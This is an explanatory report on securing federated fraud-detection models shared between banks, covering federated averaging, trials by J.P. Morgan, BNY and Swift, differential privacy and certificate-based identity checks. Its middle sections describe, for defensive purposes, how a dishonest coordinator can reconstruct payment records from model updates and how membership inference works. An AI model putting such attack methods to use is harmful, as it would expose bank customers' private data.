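# Security standards for machine learning shared between banks, and what they leave uncovered

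## How banks train a shared model and what has to be secured

Federated learning is a method by which several organisations train one machine learning model together while each keeps its data on its own computers. Google researchers developed it for mobile phones in the 2010s. Banks took an interest mainly because of fraud: a bank can train a fraud detector on its own customers' payments, but the criminals use other banks too, and the banks often cannot put all their records in one place. In a federated system each participating institution, or member bank, trains the model on its own records and sends out only the resulting change in the model's parameters, which is its update. A coordinator collects the updates, combines them and sends the improved model back. (Technical papers call the member banks clients, and the coordinator a server or aggregator.)

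Customer records stay at each bank, but training a shared model creates new risks, because the coordinator takes in numbers from machines it does not control and every bank then runs the resulting model on its own customers' payments. A security standard for such a system therefore has to cover what a single member can do to a model that all the others rely on, as well as the usual concerns of bank computing, such as encrypted connections and access rights.

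### Why one bank sees only part of a fraud

Suppose a fraudster talks a customer of bank A into sending money to an account at bank B. Minutes later the money moves on to bank C, where someone withdraws it. Bank A has a record of an unusual payment to a new payee, bank B of a recently opened account that received money and soon sent it on, and bank C of a cash withdrawal. Any of these could be innocent. "Scams are not confined within the boundary of one bank," said Gan Kim Yong, Singapore's deputy prime minister and the chairman of its central bank, as quoted in *S’pore unveils AI missions to fight financial crime, improve SME financing* (Chiang, 2026).

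A bank can also lack data on whole kinds of fraud. *Project AIKYA*, a report by Upadhyay, Tickoo and colleagues on a joint experiment by J.P. Morgan and BNY (the Bank of New York), gives the example of an institution that works mostly in Asia and so has little data on anomalies common in North America. Its detector may be nearly useless against unfamiliar kinds of fraud, even if it is excellent at catching those in its data.

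These two gaps are different, though people often confuse them. Federated learning in its usual form helps with missing experience. If bank B has learned what a pass-through account looks like, the other members gain that knowledge through the shared model. But each training example still comes from one bank's books, so no example contains the whole path from A to C. Following the money along that path requires joining the banks' records.

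### Why banks do not simply pool their data

One common database would close both gaps, but Upadhyay and colleagues write that legal, regulatory and competitive considerations often make it impractical, and that privacy laws restrict data sharing even between regions of the same organisation. A bank's payment records would show competitors who its best customers are and what they do with their money. A single break-in could also expose the customers of every member bank. *The Role of Federated Learning in Improving Financial Security* (Kennedy, Hilal and Momeni, 2025) adds that centralising financial data raises the risk of breaches and complicates compliance with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law.

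A determined regulator can overcome some of these obstacles, however. On May 4, 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (2026), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, announced that it was pooling historical transaction data from five banks to train and evaluate models that detect likely scams. The authority provides the environment where the data are stored. It limits access to authorised staff, monitors the environment continuously and has promised to delete all the data when the trial ends. The banks hash the account numbers, using a one-way function to replace each number with another value, so that only the contributing bank can identify each account.

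The announcement doesn't specify whether the banks mix a secret key into the hashing. Without one, anyone who knows the function can hash every possible account number and look for matches, because account numbers are short. Security therefore depends a good deal on the other safeguards, most of which require trust in the supervisor that runs the environment. According to Chiang, the authority will begin a design study in early 2027 on how a permanent system should work, including its governance.

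In Singapore's trial, the records move, whereas in federated learning they stay at each bank. The model can therefore, in principle, learn from patterns that cross from one bank to another. A group of banks in several countries would find this hard to copy without one supervisor they all trust to hold the data.

### One training round

A hypothetical consortium has ten member banks. Two large banks have 25 million payment records each, three medium-sized banks have 10 million each, and five small banks have 4 million each, for a total of 100 million. The banks have appointed a company to run the coordinator, and that company rents its servers from a cloud provider. Each bank uses the finished model to score live payments before the money leaves, and holds back those that score too high. A mistake by the model can therefore immediately let a fraudulent payment through or hold up a legitimate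 one, such as a customer's rent.

Before training starts, the banks have to agree on the shape of the model, which facts about a payment go into it, and a common scale for those facts. The scale is harder to settle than it sounds, because if one bank's typical payment is fifty times another's, their models will treat different amounts as large. Upadhyay and colleagues describe setting a common scale securely as an open problem. They avoided the problem by giving both banks synthetic datasets made for the purpose, which was possible because nothing in the experiment was real.

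A round then goes like this:

1. The coordinator sends the current model to all ten banks.
2. Each bank trains the model on its own records, usually for one pass or a few, and the parameters shift a little.
3. Each bank subtracts the parameters it received from the ones it now has. It sends this difference, its update, to the coordinator, together with the number of records it trained on.
4. The coordinator averages the updates, giving more weight to banks with more records, and adds the average to the model.
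5. The new model goes back to the banks and the next round begins, until further rounds bring no improvement.

The standard rule for step 4 is federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues published in 2017. Write $w_t$ for the model's parameters at the start of round $t$, $\Delta_k$ for the update from bank $k$, $n_k$ for that bank's number of records and $n$ for the total. Then

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k=1}^{10} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k .$$

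In the consortium, each large bank has a weight of 0.25, each medium-sized one 0.10 and each small one 0.04. Suppose a parameter starts at 0.500. Training raises it by 0.04 at each large bank, lowers it by 0.02 at each medium-sized one and raises it by 0.01 at each small one. Using each group's total weight, the average change is 0.5 × 0.04 − 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.016, so the parameter moves to 0.516. The coordinator does this for every parameter in the model. In some systems, the banks send the retrained parameters instead of the changes. The result is the same because the weights add up to one.

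The formula relies on each bank to report its number of records honestly, because the coordinator never sees the records and cannot count them. If a small bank with 4 million records reports 100 million, the apparent total rises to 196 million and that bank's weight rises from 4% to 51%, even though it hasn't changed its update.

### Different customers, or different facts about the same payment

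The ten banks hold the same kind of record about different customers. This is called horizontal federated learning, and averaging works there because every bank trains a model with the same inputs.

In the vertical setting, the parties hold different facts about the same payments. A payment network has the payment message, which gives the sender, receiver, amount and time. The receiving bank has information the network lacks, such as the account's age or a warning flag on it. Neither can train the full model alone, and averaging their parameters would make no sense because the parameters belong to different inputs. The parties first have to match their records by payment or account without revealing their customer lists to each other. They then exchange intermediate results about individual payments during training, and often again whenever the model scores a new payment. Vertical training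 can use some of the cross-bank information that horizontal training misses, but it also sends more data between the parties, and a security rule written for averaged updates may not fit it.

The number of participants also matters. Kennedy and colleagues distinguish "cross-silo" learning, among a small number of trusted institutions, from "cross-device" learning, on devices such as phones and card terminals. A phone maker may train across millions of handsets. It has no contract governing how any particular handset behaves in training, and many drop out of a given round, but one bad handset barely affects the average. Ten banks know each other's identities and can sign contracts, and a bank that misbehaves can lose its licence. But each bank is a tenth of the membership, and two hold a quarter of the weight each, so a defence that relies on many good participants to outweigh a few bad ones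 is much less effective.

### What banks have tried so far

Shared training between banks is still mostly experimental. In Project Aikya, an experiment by J.P. Morgan and BNY, Upadhyay and colleagues set up two banks with synthetic payments. Bank 1's model had learned to catch payments made far from where the customer should be, and Bank 2's had learned to catch large payments from very new accounts. Each was poor at catching the other's type of anomaly. Averaging the two specialised models at first made both worse, even at what they had already learned. The banks retrained on their own data and averaged again, and by the fourth round the shared model caught both types of anomaly at both banks.

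This is reasonable evidence that the mechanism works on an easy problem. Between 25% and 35% of the payments in the data were anomalous, whereas fraud typically makes up less than 1% of real payments. The network was also controlled, with trusted participants. BNY's page on the project, *Enhanced Anomaly Detection in Financial Transactions through Decentralized AI*, describes a proof of concept and says the product "is not yet available".

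*Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* (Roth, Tickoo and colleagues, March 2026) reports on a larger successor by J.P. Morgan, BNY, the Royal Bank of Canada, the security company DeepTempo and the chip maker NVIDIA, whose FLARE software ran the training. The researchers simulated five banks with 200,000 synthetic payments each, of which 0.5% to 0.6% were fraudulent. The data included four types of fraud, and no bank had examples of all four. They measured performance by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of frauds caught. Models that each bank trained alone averaged 0.643. The federated model reached 0.903 after 20 rounds, and a model trained on all the data in one place reached 0.925.

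So federated training recovered most of what pooling would have given, at least on these data. The comparison with banks working alone calls for more caution, because the researchers tested each lone model on types of fraud they had kept out of its training data, and it unsurprisingly did badly. Real banks overlap more, so their gain could be much smaller. All five simulated banks also had the same number of records (Aikya's two were of similar size), which made the weights in the averaging formula equal. We can therefore learn little from these experiments about a consortium in which two members hold half the data.

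Roth and colleagues also tried differential privacy, which adds a controlled amount of noise during training so that the result reveals little about any one record. A smaller value of the privacy parameter, epsilon, means more privacy. With 100 rounds of training, the F1 score was 0.920 without noise, 0.879 at an epsilon of 10 and 0.791 at an epsilon of 1. They note that even a drop of 0.04 has a measurable effect on fraud caught and false alarms at high payment volumes.

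The project used synthetic data, and all five sites were machines in NVIDIA's cloud, isolated from each other, although J.P. Morgan's public summary describes each institution training "a locally hosted AI model on its own data". Roth and colleagues call for a trial on real transactions in shadow mode, in which the model scores payments but nobody acts on the scores. Swift, the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, has also run trials, using a design that, according to Google Cloud, starts from Swift's own pre-trained anomaly model.

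The most important limitation for security is that Roth and colleagues assumed honest participants throughout and did not test what happens when one sends a manipulated update.

### Who might attack, and what to ask

An outsider might try to eavesdrop on the consortium's connections or pose as a member bank. Outsiders can also do harm without breaking into anything, because fraudsters are bank customers too and their payments end up in some bank's training records. A patient group could make many harmless payments that follow a certain pattern, hoping the model learns to treat that pattern as legitimate.

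An intruder inside one bank is in a stronger position. This could be a hacker who has taken over the training machine or an employee with access to it. The bank is honest and may not notice the intrusion. Whatever the intruder sends arrives in the bank's name, because it uses the bank's genuine credentials and encrypted connection.

A dishonest bank can do everything an intruder can, with the support of its own management. Outright sabotage seems unlikely from a licensed institution. It is easier to imagine a bank inflating its record count, submitting useless contributions while still benefiting from the shared model, or studying the model for hints about competitors' customers.

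A curious coordinator runs every step correctly but examines the updates for what they reveal. A coordinator can also be compromised, either by the company that operates it or by someone who breaks into its rented servers. It can then leave out a bank's update or send the banks an altered model. A compromised coordinator is the worst case in the example, because all ten banks would use the altered model on live payments.

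Three questions apply to any such system and to any standard that claims to cover it: who is taking part, whether the update is sound, and what the update reveals. Answering one does not answer the others. An intruder at an honest bank passes every identity check and can still poison the shared model, which means corrupting it through false training data or a manipulated update. Even a sound update from a genuine bank can reveal information about that bank's customers.

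Project Aikya was an early experiment that set out to test accuracy and left much of security aside, so its success is not evidence about security. A bank joined the network by sending the server a request for authorisation, and the operators already knew and trusted both banks. The experiment relied on trust for soundness too. Upadhyay and colleagues note that research has shown that information about training data can be extracted before or after the updates are combined, and that their experiment used no privacy-enhancing technology. With only two members, averaging doesn't hide either bank's parameters from the other. If the two have equal weight, either bank can double the average and subtract its own parameters to get the other's.

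### What kind of rule binds whom

A consortium looking for instructions will find documents that differ widely in how binding they are and are easy to confuse. A law binds the banks, and an authority or a court can punish a breach, but laws are usually the vaguest of these documents. A law may require "appropriate" security and leave the bank to work out what this means for a model update.

Supervisory guidance sets out how a regulator reads the law or what it expects to find when it inspects a bank. It does not normally create a legal duty by itself, but banks follow it closely because the regulator that writes it also inspects them. Guidance gives banks less lasting protection than a statute because the regulator can change its mind. For example, *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* (Pape, 2026) reports that in June 2026 FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit,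 clarified what information banks may share with each other to stop scams. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, welcomed the clarification and then asked Congress to write the protection into law.

Experts at bodies such as ISO and the IEEE write technical standards to agree on a common way of doing something. A standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. A contract is the more promising route for the ten banks, because they can make a standard a condition of membership and expel any bank that fails to meet it. But this works only if the standard contains testable requirements. Many standards define terms and describe an architecture, and a bank can conform to one of these without being any harder to attack.

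Finally, a product guide is a software maker's explanation of what its product can do and how to set it up. It is often the most precise of these documents, down to the names of individual settings. But no one is obliged to follow it, and the maker can rewrite it with the next release. The consortium can learn from a guide that a protection exists and how to switch it on, but not whether all ten banks have done so.

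Banks that have tried shared training seem well aware that standards are missing. Upadhyay and colleagues leave open who would own the finished model and how members would coordinate its versions. They ask the industry for open standards on evaluation and governance. They also suggest a common onboarding framework, because the legal and compliance work grows quickly with each bank that joins.

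## Swift's tests of shared fraud detection, and what leaks from model updates

Swift has taken part in two public tests of shared fraud detection. It supplied artificial payment data for a prize challenge that the British and American governments held in 2022 and 2023, and in September 2025 it announced the results of its own trial with 13 banks. The challenge was about privacy, and its organisers invited researchers to attack the best entries. A model update can reveal a customer's payment, which helps explain what the attackers were looking for.

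### Reading a payment back from an update

The first layer of a simple neural network is a row of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the facts about a payment by its weights, adds a constant called its bias, and passes on the total if it is positive. If the total is zero or less, the neuron passes on nothing, and training on that payment leaves the neuron's parameters as they were. Otherwise, one training step changes the bias by some amount $c$ and each weight by $c$ times the fact it multiplies. Someone who sees both changes can divide one by the other and get the fact back:

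$$\Delta b = c, \qquad \Delta w_i = c\,x_i, \qquad \frac{\Delta w_i}{\Delta b} = x_i .$$

Suppose a small bank in the ten-bank consortium trains the model for one step on a single payment, whose amount, account age and time of day are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.5 on the common scale. If the bias changes by 0.020, the corresponding weights change by 0.016, 0.002 and 0.010. Dividing each weight change by the bias change recovers the payment's three values exactly.

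But banks train on many payments at once, and the changes add up. If a second payment with the values 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3 adds 0.010 to the bias, the same divisions give 0.60, 0.37 and 0.43, which match neither payment. An attacker can usually see when two reconstructed photographs have run together, but a blended payment record looks like any other. In *No More Guessing*, Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026) write that this difficulty has contributed to the impression that tables of numbers are less vulnerable than images, and they describe an attack that overcomes the difficulty.

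The attacker in their study is a dishonest coordinator who can choose the parameters that the banks receive. The coordinator gives every neuron in the first layer the same weights, so they all compute the same score for a given record, and varies only the biases, which act as thresholds. One neuron might respond to every record that scores above 0.50, and its neighbour to every record above 0.49. The coordinator also sets the later layers so that each neuron's effect on the output is a known constant. After correcting for that constant, it subtracts one neuron's changes from the other's. The difference comes only from records that score between 0.49 and 0.50. If only one record falls in that range, the coordinator can recover it by division.

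The coordinator still has to check that it has isolated a single record and not a blend of several. In the next round, it randomly changes the model's last layer and splits the interval with more thresholds. A single record produces the same numbers as before, up to a common multiple, while the proportions of a blend change. Diana and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this test is correct with probability 1. The attack also recovers the value the model was learning to predict, which in a fraud detector would be the fraud label.

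In a test on income records from a US census survey, the coordinator recovered all 2,048 of the target's records within 11 rounds, with no false reconstructions. An earlier attack needed 20 rounds. After four rounds, it had produced nearly 1,000 correct records and about 430 false ones, which the attacker could not tell apart.

A bank is a harder target than this. The smallest member of the consortium has 4 million records, and the attacked layer had 1,000 neurons, so giving each record its own threshold would take at least 4,000 rounds. The payment fraud model that Roth and colleagues trained had only 64 neurons in its first layer. In the main experiments, the target also took a single step over all its data before reporting, while banks that use federated averaging take many steps, which obscures how any one record affected the update. But an attacker could target only the largest payments,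 which are few, far apart and probably the most interesting, by making the score depend on the amount and placing its thresholds at the top of the range.

Diana and colleagues assume that the banks train whatever model they receive without checking it. A bank that did check could spot the simplest version of the attack, because it would be unusual for all neurons in the first layer to have identical weights. A standard could easily require this check.

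It would not stop attacks that need no tampering. In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) borrow a technique called peeling from the theory of codes that repair incomplete data. Each recovered record can help separate the mixtures it was part of, which may expose the next. From a single round of honest training, an attacker who only observed the update recovered 94–100% of the images in batches of up to 128. That figure is for photographs, but their eight benchmarks also include tabular data, and they report a wide margin over earlier attacks. The result again concerns updates from a single step. The number of records a bank covers in a step and the number of steps it takes before it reports affect both efficiency and how much the coordinator can read.

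### Finding out whether a record was in the training data

Membership inference is a more limited attack, in which the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether a model was trained on it. If the record is a payment and the model comes from one bank, a positive result confirms that the customer banks there.

*From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of federated learning, describes two ways to tell whether a record was in the training data. An attacker who can see updates looks at how strongly the record would change the model. A record the model has already learned produces a small change, and an unfamiliar one usually produces a larger one. An attacker who can only query the finished model looks at its confidence, which tends to be higher on records from the training data. The second method matters for the consortium because all ten banks hold the finished model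 and can query it as often as they like.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held an event in 2025 at which teams tried such attacks on models trained with genetic data. The winner of the membership track on unprotected models describes the attack in *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (de Carvalho Bertoli, 2026). Four participants had each trained a model to predict the seed colour of soybean plants. The attacker was a malicious coordinator working with one dishonest participant, and could query the other participants' models but not see inside them. It trained seven attack models and also measured the target model's error on each record. It learned how to combine these signals from the dishonest participant's records, because it knew which of them had been used in training.

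The combined attack tried to assign each of 73 records to the right participant or to none. It was right 53% of the time, compared with about 26% for random assignment. The result was more alarming in a closer test on one participant's model, where the attack identified all 13 records that had been in the training data, with at most three false alarms among 103 records that had not.

These models were unusually easy to attack. There were few plants, each with 125,767 gene variants, and each participant trained for 100 passes over its data, all of which make a model more likely to memorise. A fraud model trains on millions of payments with far fewer facts about each, so it should memorise less. Unusual payments are the likely exception, because the model has few similar examples to learn from.

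### What differential privacy promises, and what it costs

Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on both kinds of leak. Let $K$ be a training procedure with some randomness in it, and let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be any two datasets that differ in a single record. The procedure is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[K(D_1) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[K(D_2) \in S].$$

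Including or leaving out one payment can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. That factor is 1.1 at an epsilon of 0.1, 2.7 at 1, and about 22,000 at 10. An attacker who starts out 50% sure that a payment was in the data can be at most 73% sure after seeing the model if epsilon is 1, and at most 99.995% sure if epsilon is 10.

To train under this definition, a bank usually computes how each record would change the model and shrinks any change that is too large to a fixed maximum size. It then adds up the changes, adds random noise in proportion to the maximum, and updates the model. The shrinking ensures that no payment can have more influence than the noise is meant to hide. Each update uses up some of the privacy allowance, so a stated epsilon means little unless it covers the whole training run, as it does in the experiments by Roth and colleagues.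 Every bank in those experiments adds its own noise before sending anything, so the protection holds against the coordinator as well.

Training of this kind meets a slightly weaker definition, which adds a small allowance, $\delta$, to the right-hand side. The NIST event set $\delta$ at 1 in 100,000, which may be small enough for a few hundred plants. But a procedure that published each record with that probability would also satisfy the weaker definition, and at a bank with 4 million payments it would publish about 40 of them. A standard that fixed epsilon but left $\delta$ to the banks would let them choose a value that allows this kind of disclosure.

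Actual attacks do much worse than the formula permits. In the soybean event, an epsilon of 10 brought the combined attack down to 25% accuracy, no better than chance, and in the closer test it found none of the 13 training records. An epsilon of 200, at which the formal guarantee is meaningless, still reduced accuracy from 53% to 38%. It would be risky to rely on this gap. At that same epsilon of 200, and with at most one false alarm allowed, a simpler attack found none of the 13 records while the combined attack found four. Someone who had tried only the simpler attack would have concluded that the models were safe. (With 13 records the percentages are rough, as de Carvalho Bertoli acknowledges, but the four were real.)

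The noise also makes the model worse, and how much worse depends heavily on the data. In simulations with the soybean data, accuracy was about 93% without noise and 80–85% at an epsilon of 200. At an epsilon of 10, which stopped the attacks, accuracy fell to between 16% and 47%. Guessing would give about 25%, so the model was no longer learning. Noise does less harm with payment data, because it averages out over many more records. In the payment experiment by Roth and colleagues, the F1 score was 0.889 at an epsilon of 50 and only 0.01 lower at 10, so most of the loss had already occurred at 50. On these figures, a bank that is willing to add noise has little reason to choose 50 over the stronger protection of 10.

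Roth and colleagues use differential privacy to protect single samples, which here means single payments. For a customer who appears in 50 payments, the bound has 50 times the epsilon, so an epsilon of 1, which looks strong, could in the worst case give that person very little protection. Differential privacy also doesn't hide facts about a bank's customers as a group, which a competitor might find more useful than any one payment.

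### The prize challenge of 2022–23

The UK and US governments announced the challenge in December 2021 and named the winners in March 2023. The prize pool was $1.6 million, according to the UK government's *The United Kingdom and the United States Announce Winners of Challenge*. One track concerned pandemics and the other financial crime. Innovate UK Business Connect's *Financial Crime Prevention Technical Brief* describes the financial crime task.

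Swift created a dataset of artificial payments among 50 institutions over about a month. Each row listed the two banks, the payer and payee with their accounts and addresses, the amount, the currency and the time, and a label marked the anomalous payments. A second dataset represented what the banks knew. It listed accounts with their holders' details and a flag, which might show that an account was recently opened, frozen or under monitoring. Together the datasets had about 4 million rows. Swift drew the payment data from simple statistical distributions unrelated to its real traffic, so the accuracy scores are weak evidence of how well a model would detect real fraud.

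The data was split vertically, with all the payments on one computer, or node, and the account data on one to ten others. Each bank's accounts were on a single node. To score a payment, the system first had to find the banks that held the relevant accounts. A payment from bank A to bank D through B and C appeared as three rows with a shared reference, and only A and D held those accounts. The finished model was for Swift's use. This setup is quite different from ten banks averaging updates from similar records, so a good result in the challenge doesn't show that such averaging is safe.

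For comparison, each team also trained an ordinary model on all the data in one place. The judges gave up to 35 points out of 100 for privacy, 20 for accuracy, and 20 for efficiency and scaling to more banks combined. The rest were for innovation, ease of use and adaptability. The organisers ruled out special hardware such as trusted execution environments, which shield a computation from the machine's operator, because they wanted every entry to run on identical equipment.

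Qi, in *Meet the Final Winners of the U.S. PETs Prize Challenge* (2023), reports that seven teams submitted complete entries to the American financial track and four became finalists. All the top teams used differential privacy, and most added cryptography to protect data in transit between the parties. They differed in where they put the work:

- Scarlet Pets, from Rutgers University, came first. The banks extracted useful features from their account data and passed them on in a privacy-preserving encoding, and the payment network then trained the classifier by itself.
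- PPMLHuskies, a team from universities in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil, had the network and the banks compute features jointly under encryption. A differentially private method then trained the model on them.
- ILLIDAN Lab, from Michigan State University and the University of Calgary, combined the two kinds of federated learning. The banks trained a shared feature extractor horizontally, and the system then joined their features to the payments vertically.
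- Visa Research won a special prize for a design that exploits how little the banks hold. If a flag can only be normal or abnormal, the network can compute the model's update for both cases, and a cryptographic protocol picks the right one without showing the network which it was.

In Britain the University of Cambridge shared first place with STARLIT, a team from the company Privitar, University College London and Cardiff University.

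### Spies, but not saboteurs

In the brief's section on threats, the organisers asked teams to consider everything from participants who follow the rules but study what they receive to malicious coordinators and member banks. They included the malicious cases because banks might hand the computing to an untrusted cloud provider and outsiders might break into one or several banks, not because they suspected the institutions themselves.

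Dishonest members were therefore in scope, but only as people who might try to learn something. The section lists membership inference and attribute inference, in which the attacker works out a missing fact about someone, but not poisoning. Teams were told in general terms to take established "privacy and security vulnerabilities" into account, and a careful team could have taken that to include poisoning, but the scoring gave no points for keeping a corrupted update out of the model. Nothing the judges measured covered a bank that fed the system false flags to get certain payments through. The ILLIDAN team says it went further. *A Privacy-Preserving Hybrid Federated Learning Framework for Financial Crime Detection* (2023) includes the team's own tests of its design against "common malicious attacks".

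In the American challenge, independent attackers, or red teams, could study the entrants' papers from November 2022 and had full access to the code for two and a half weeks in February 2023. Judges scored the red teams on how completely an attack broke the entry's privacy claims (40 points of 100), how realistic the attack was (30), whether it would work on other designs (20) and how new it was (10). The organisers then used the red teams' findings to settle the final ranking of the entries.

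The ETH Zurich team that won the American red-team contest targeted the banks' account flags. On NIST's page *US-UK PETs Prize Challenge*, the team reports "highly generalizable attacks with near-perfect accuracy" that revealed whether an account had a flag. This leak is serious because a flag can mean that the bank is watching the customer. The summary doesn't identify the designs that failed or explain the method, so it doesn't show that every winning design was broken.

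Such attacks could succeed even though the top entries all used differential privacy, possibly because the guarantee, as teams usually apply it, covers the records a model trained on, while a vertical system also needs the banks' data each time it scores a new payment. If the network can calculate a payment's score both with and without a flag, and the two scores differ, it can tell from the actual score whether the flag is there, however much noise was added during training. The ten-bank consortium avoids this problem because each bank scores its own payments with its own data.

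Anthony Cardillo, who competed alone as Entmoot and took second place, regarded the underlying methods as sound and instead read the source code line by line for mistakes in how the teams had applied them. Blackbird Labs, which came third, also checked the software for errors after reading the plans. A standard that only tells banks to use differential privacy or encryption would miss these mistakes, so a consortium would need someone to inspect the code it runs.

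### The trial with 13 banks

Swift began its own project in May 2024, when it announced that it had convened ten institutions, including Deutsche Bank, HSBC and BNY Mellon, to test federated learning and other secure ways of combining data (Swift, 2024). By December it planned to involve 12. *Google Cloud and Swift pioneer advanced AI and federated learning tech* (Dave and Santhanagopalan, 2024) describes a design in which Swift would coordinate the training and the banks would train Swift's existing anomaly model on their own labelled fraud cases. The server would run in a trusted execution environment, and a secure aggregation protocol would keep it from seeing any single bank's contribution. Rhino Health was to supply the federated learning software, and Capgemini was to put the system together.

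In principle, this is a stronger design than anything in Project Aikya, where the two banks relied on trust. But it depends on the kind of hardware that the prize challenge had excluded, so the red teams' work in 2023 doesn't show how well that part resists attack.

In September 2025, Swift reported the results of two experiments involving thirteen banks (Swift, 2025). In the first, banks checked intelligence about suspicious accounts with each other in real time. In the second, participants used federated learning to train a model on ten million artificial transactions. This model was twice as effective at identifying known frauds as one trained on a single institution's data.

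That is encouraging, but the announcement gives too little detail to interpret the result. "Twice as effective" could mean that the share of frauds caught rose from 10% to 20%, or from 45% to 90%. The announcement also gives no figure for false alarms, and a detector can always catch more fraud by stopping more honest payments. "Known frauds" suggests that the test used types of fraud already labelled in the data, in which case it doesn't show how well the model would detect new types. As in Roth and colleagues' experiment, the size of the gain also depends on how the designers divided the artificial frauds among the banks.

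A companion article by Swift (2025) refers readers to an eBook, *Fighting fraud through data collaboration*, for the full results. Neither the article nor the press release reports a security test. Both mention privacy-enhancing technologies without naming them, so they don't confirm that the pilot used the protected server and aggregation protocol from the 2024 plan. Swift had earlier described its AI pilots as aligned with emerging standards such as ISO 42001 and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, but that claim concerns governance and can't replace a test in which someone tries to break into the system.

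| Kind of test | Prize challenge, 2022–23 | Swift's 13-bank trial, announced 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Judges compared each entry with a model trained on all the data | Twice as effective as a single bank's model on known frauds |
| Attempts to extract private data | Independent red teams with full access to the code; short public summaries | None in the announcements |
| Poisoned data or updates | Outside the scoring; one team reports its own tests against malicious attacks | None in the announcements |
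| False or stolen identities | Did not arise, because the organisers ran every node | None in the announcements |
| Protected server hardware | Against the rules | Part of the 2024 plan; no test in the announcements |

Swift may well have run security tests and kept the results private, as companies often do, and the banks in the trial might have seen them. But a consortium that wanted to copy the design would have no published evidence to rely on, and neither would a standards body looking for a level of protection that banks have shown they can reach.

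Swift said in 2025 that it would add participants and then start a second phase with real transactions. No public report of that phase seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The first phase used ten million artificial payments, so a leak from it harms nobody. The missing tests will matter more once the second phase begins, because a leak would then expose the banks' customers.

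## Proving who is taking part: client certificates and attestation

In the prize challenge the organisers ran every node, so no participant had to prove its identity. In the ten-bank consortium an update reaches the coordinator over a network, under the name of bank A, and anyone who relies on it might want to be sure of four separate things:

1. The sender has bank A's key.
2. The sending machine belongs to bank A.
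3. That machine is running the training code the banks agreed on.
4. The update comes from honest data.

A client certificate is good evidence that a participant holds a particular key. Special processors can provide evidence of what code a machine is running, with some serious limits. Evidence of who owns the machine comes mostly from the bank's own records, and neither technology can establish that the data are genuine.

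### A guide for government projects

Some of the most detailed public advice on identifying participants comes from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. GovTech published its guide in July 2026, according to its *Credits and Version History* (2026), to accompany a more general guide from the country's data protection commission.

GovTech wrote its *Federated Learning Deployment Guide* for project sponsors, data scientists, and security and governance teams in any organisation, not specifically for banks. It developed and tested the system described in the guide in the government's own commercial cloud. GovTech doesn't supervise banks, so no bank has to follow the advice. The guide also says that it does not replace an organisation's own security review.

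The assumptions in GovTech's *Reference Deployment at a Glance* nonetheless fit the consortium well. It describes known organisations that hold similar records about different people, with one coordinator and at least two participants. Its security baseline includes mutual TLS, signed software packages, restricted network paths and audit logs.

### One bank's certificate, from issue to departure

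Before bank A gets a certificate, the consortium has to confirm the bank's identity. GovTech's *From Simulation to Cross-Silo Cloud Deployment* lists what to confirm: the legal entity, a technical owner, a data owner and an emergency contact, along with the certificate's identifier, expiry date, owner and revocation process. The bank also makes commitments on model access, incident response and how it would leave the consortium. These checks matter as much as the cryptography, because even a technically sound certificate doesn't identify bank A if the person who requested it never worked there.

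Bank A then needs a private key, which it keeps secret and uses to sign messages, and a public key, which others use to check the signatures. A certificate authority signs a certificate, which is a file that links the public key to the bank's name. GovTech's *Appendices* gives an example with two levels, in which a root authority stays offline and a subordinate authority issues the certificates for the coordinator and the banks. If someone breaks into the subordinate authority, the consortium can replace it without rebuilding everything from the root.

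Whoever controls the certificate authority can create members. If the company that runs the coordinator also runs the authority, it can issue a certificate to an eleventh bank that doesn't exist. If that bank reported 100 million records, it would have half the total weight. GovTech allows either an authority set up for the project or an approved one that an organisation already has. Because the ten banks are competitors, they would be wiser to hold the root key jointly and have several banks approve each new member.

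Training starts with a connection from the bank to the coordinator, so the bank doesn't have to open its network to incoming traffic. When an ordinary browser connects to a website, only the website presents a certificate. In mutual TLS both sides do:

1. The coordinator sends its certificate and signs part of the exchange. Bank A checks the signature, and checks that the consortium's authority issued the certificate.
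2. Bank A sends its own certificate and signs the exchange with its private key, which never leaves the bank. Each exchange contains fresh random values, so an eavesdropper can't reuse an old signature.
3. The coordinator checks the signature, the issuer and the expiry date, and looks for the certificate on a list of revoked ones.

GovTech's *Privacy and Security Controls* advises against relying only on lists of permitted network addresses and recommends that logs include the bank's identity. At a minimum, a pilot should record who took part, when each round started and ended, which configuration it used, whether secure aggregation and differential privacy were on, who dropped out, and where the coordinator stored each version of the model. If fraud detection suddenly gets worse after round 30, the banks can then see whose updates went into that round. If secure aggregation hid the individual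 contributions, they can see only who took part.

Certificates expire, which limits how long a forgotten or stolen one can be used. But a missed renewal would shut out an honest bank. If that bank were one of the two largest members, the next round would lose a quarter of the training records. GovTech suggests an alarm when a certificate has, for example, 30 days left.

If someone steals bank A's private key, the consortium cannot wait for the certificate to expire. The authority adds the certificate to the revocation list, but the coordinator can refuse it only after receiving the new list. GovTech therefore proposes automatically checking the list's age every four hours and testing every five minutes whether the coordinator still enforces mutual TLS. Each test sends a signal only if it succeeds, so operators treat silence as a fault. GovTech puts accepting an unauthorised participant in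 its highest incident category, along with a confirmed data exposure.

Revocation doesn't remove what the thief has already contributed. The consortium has to work out from the logs which rounds are suspect and return to a model from before those rounds. GovTech's procedures include this rollback, but the banks would first have to notice the theft, and by then the thief's updates may have been going into the live model for weeks.

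When bank A leaves the consortium on good terms, the authority revokes its certificate too. Revocation stops the bank from joining further rounds, but the bank still has a copy of the model, which the other banks' data helped to train. Only the participant agreement can govern what the bank does with that copy.

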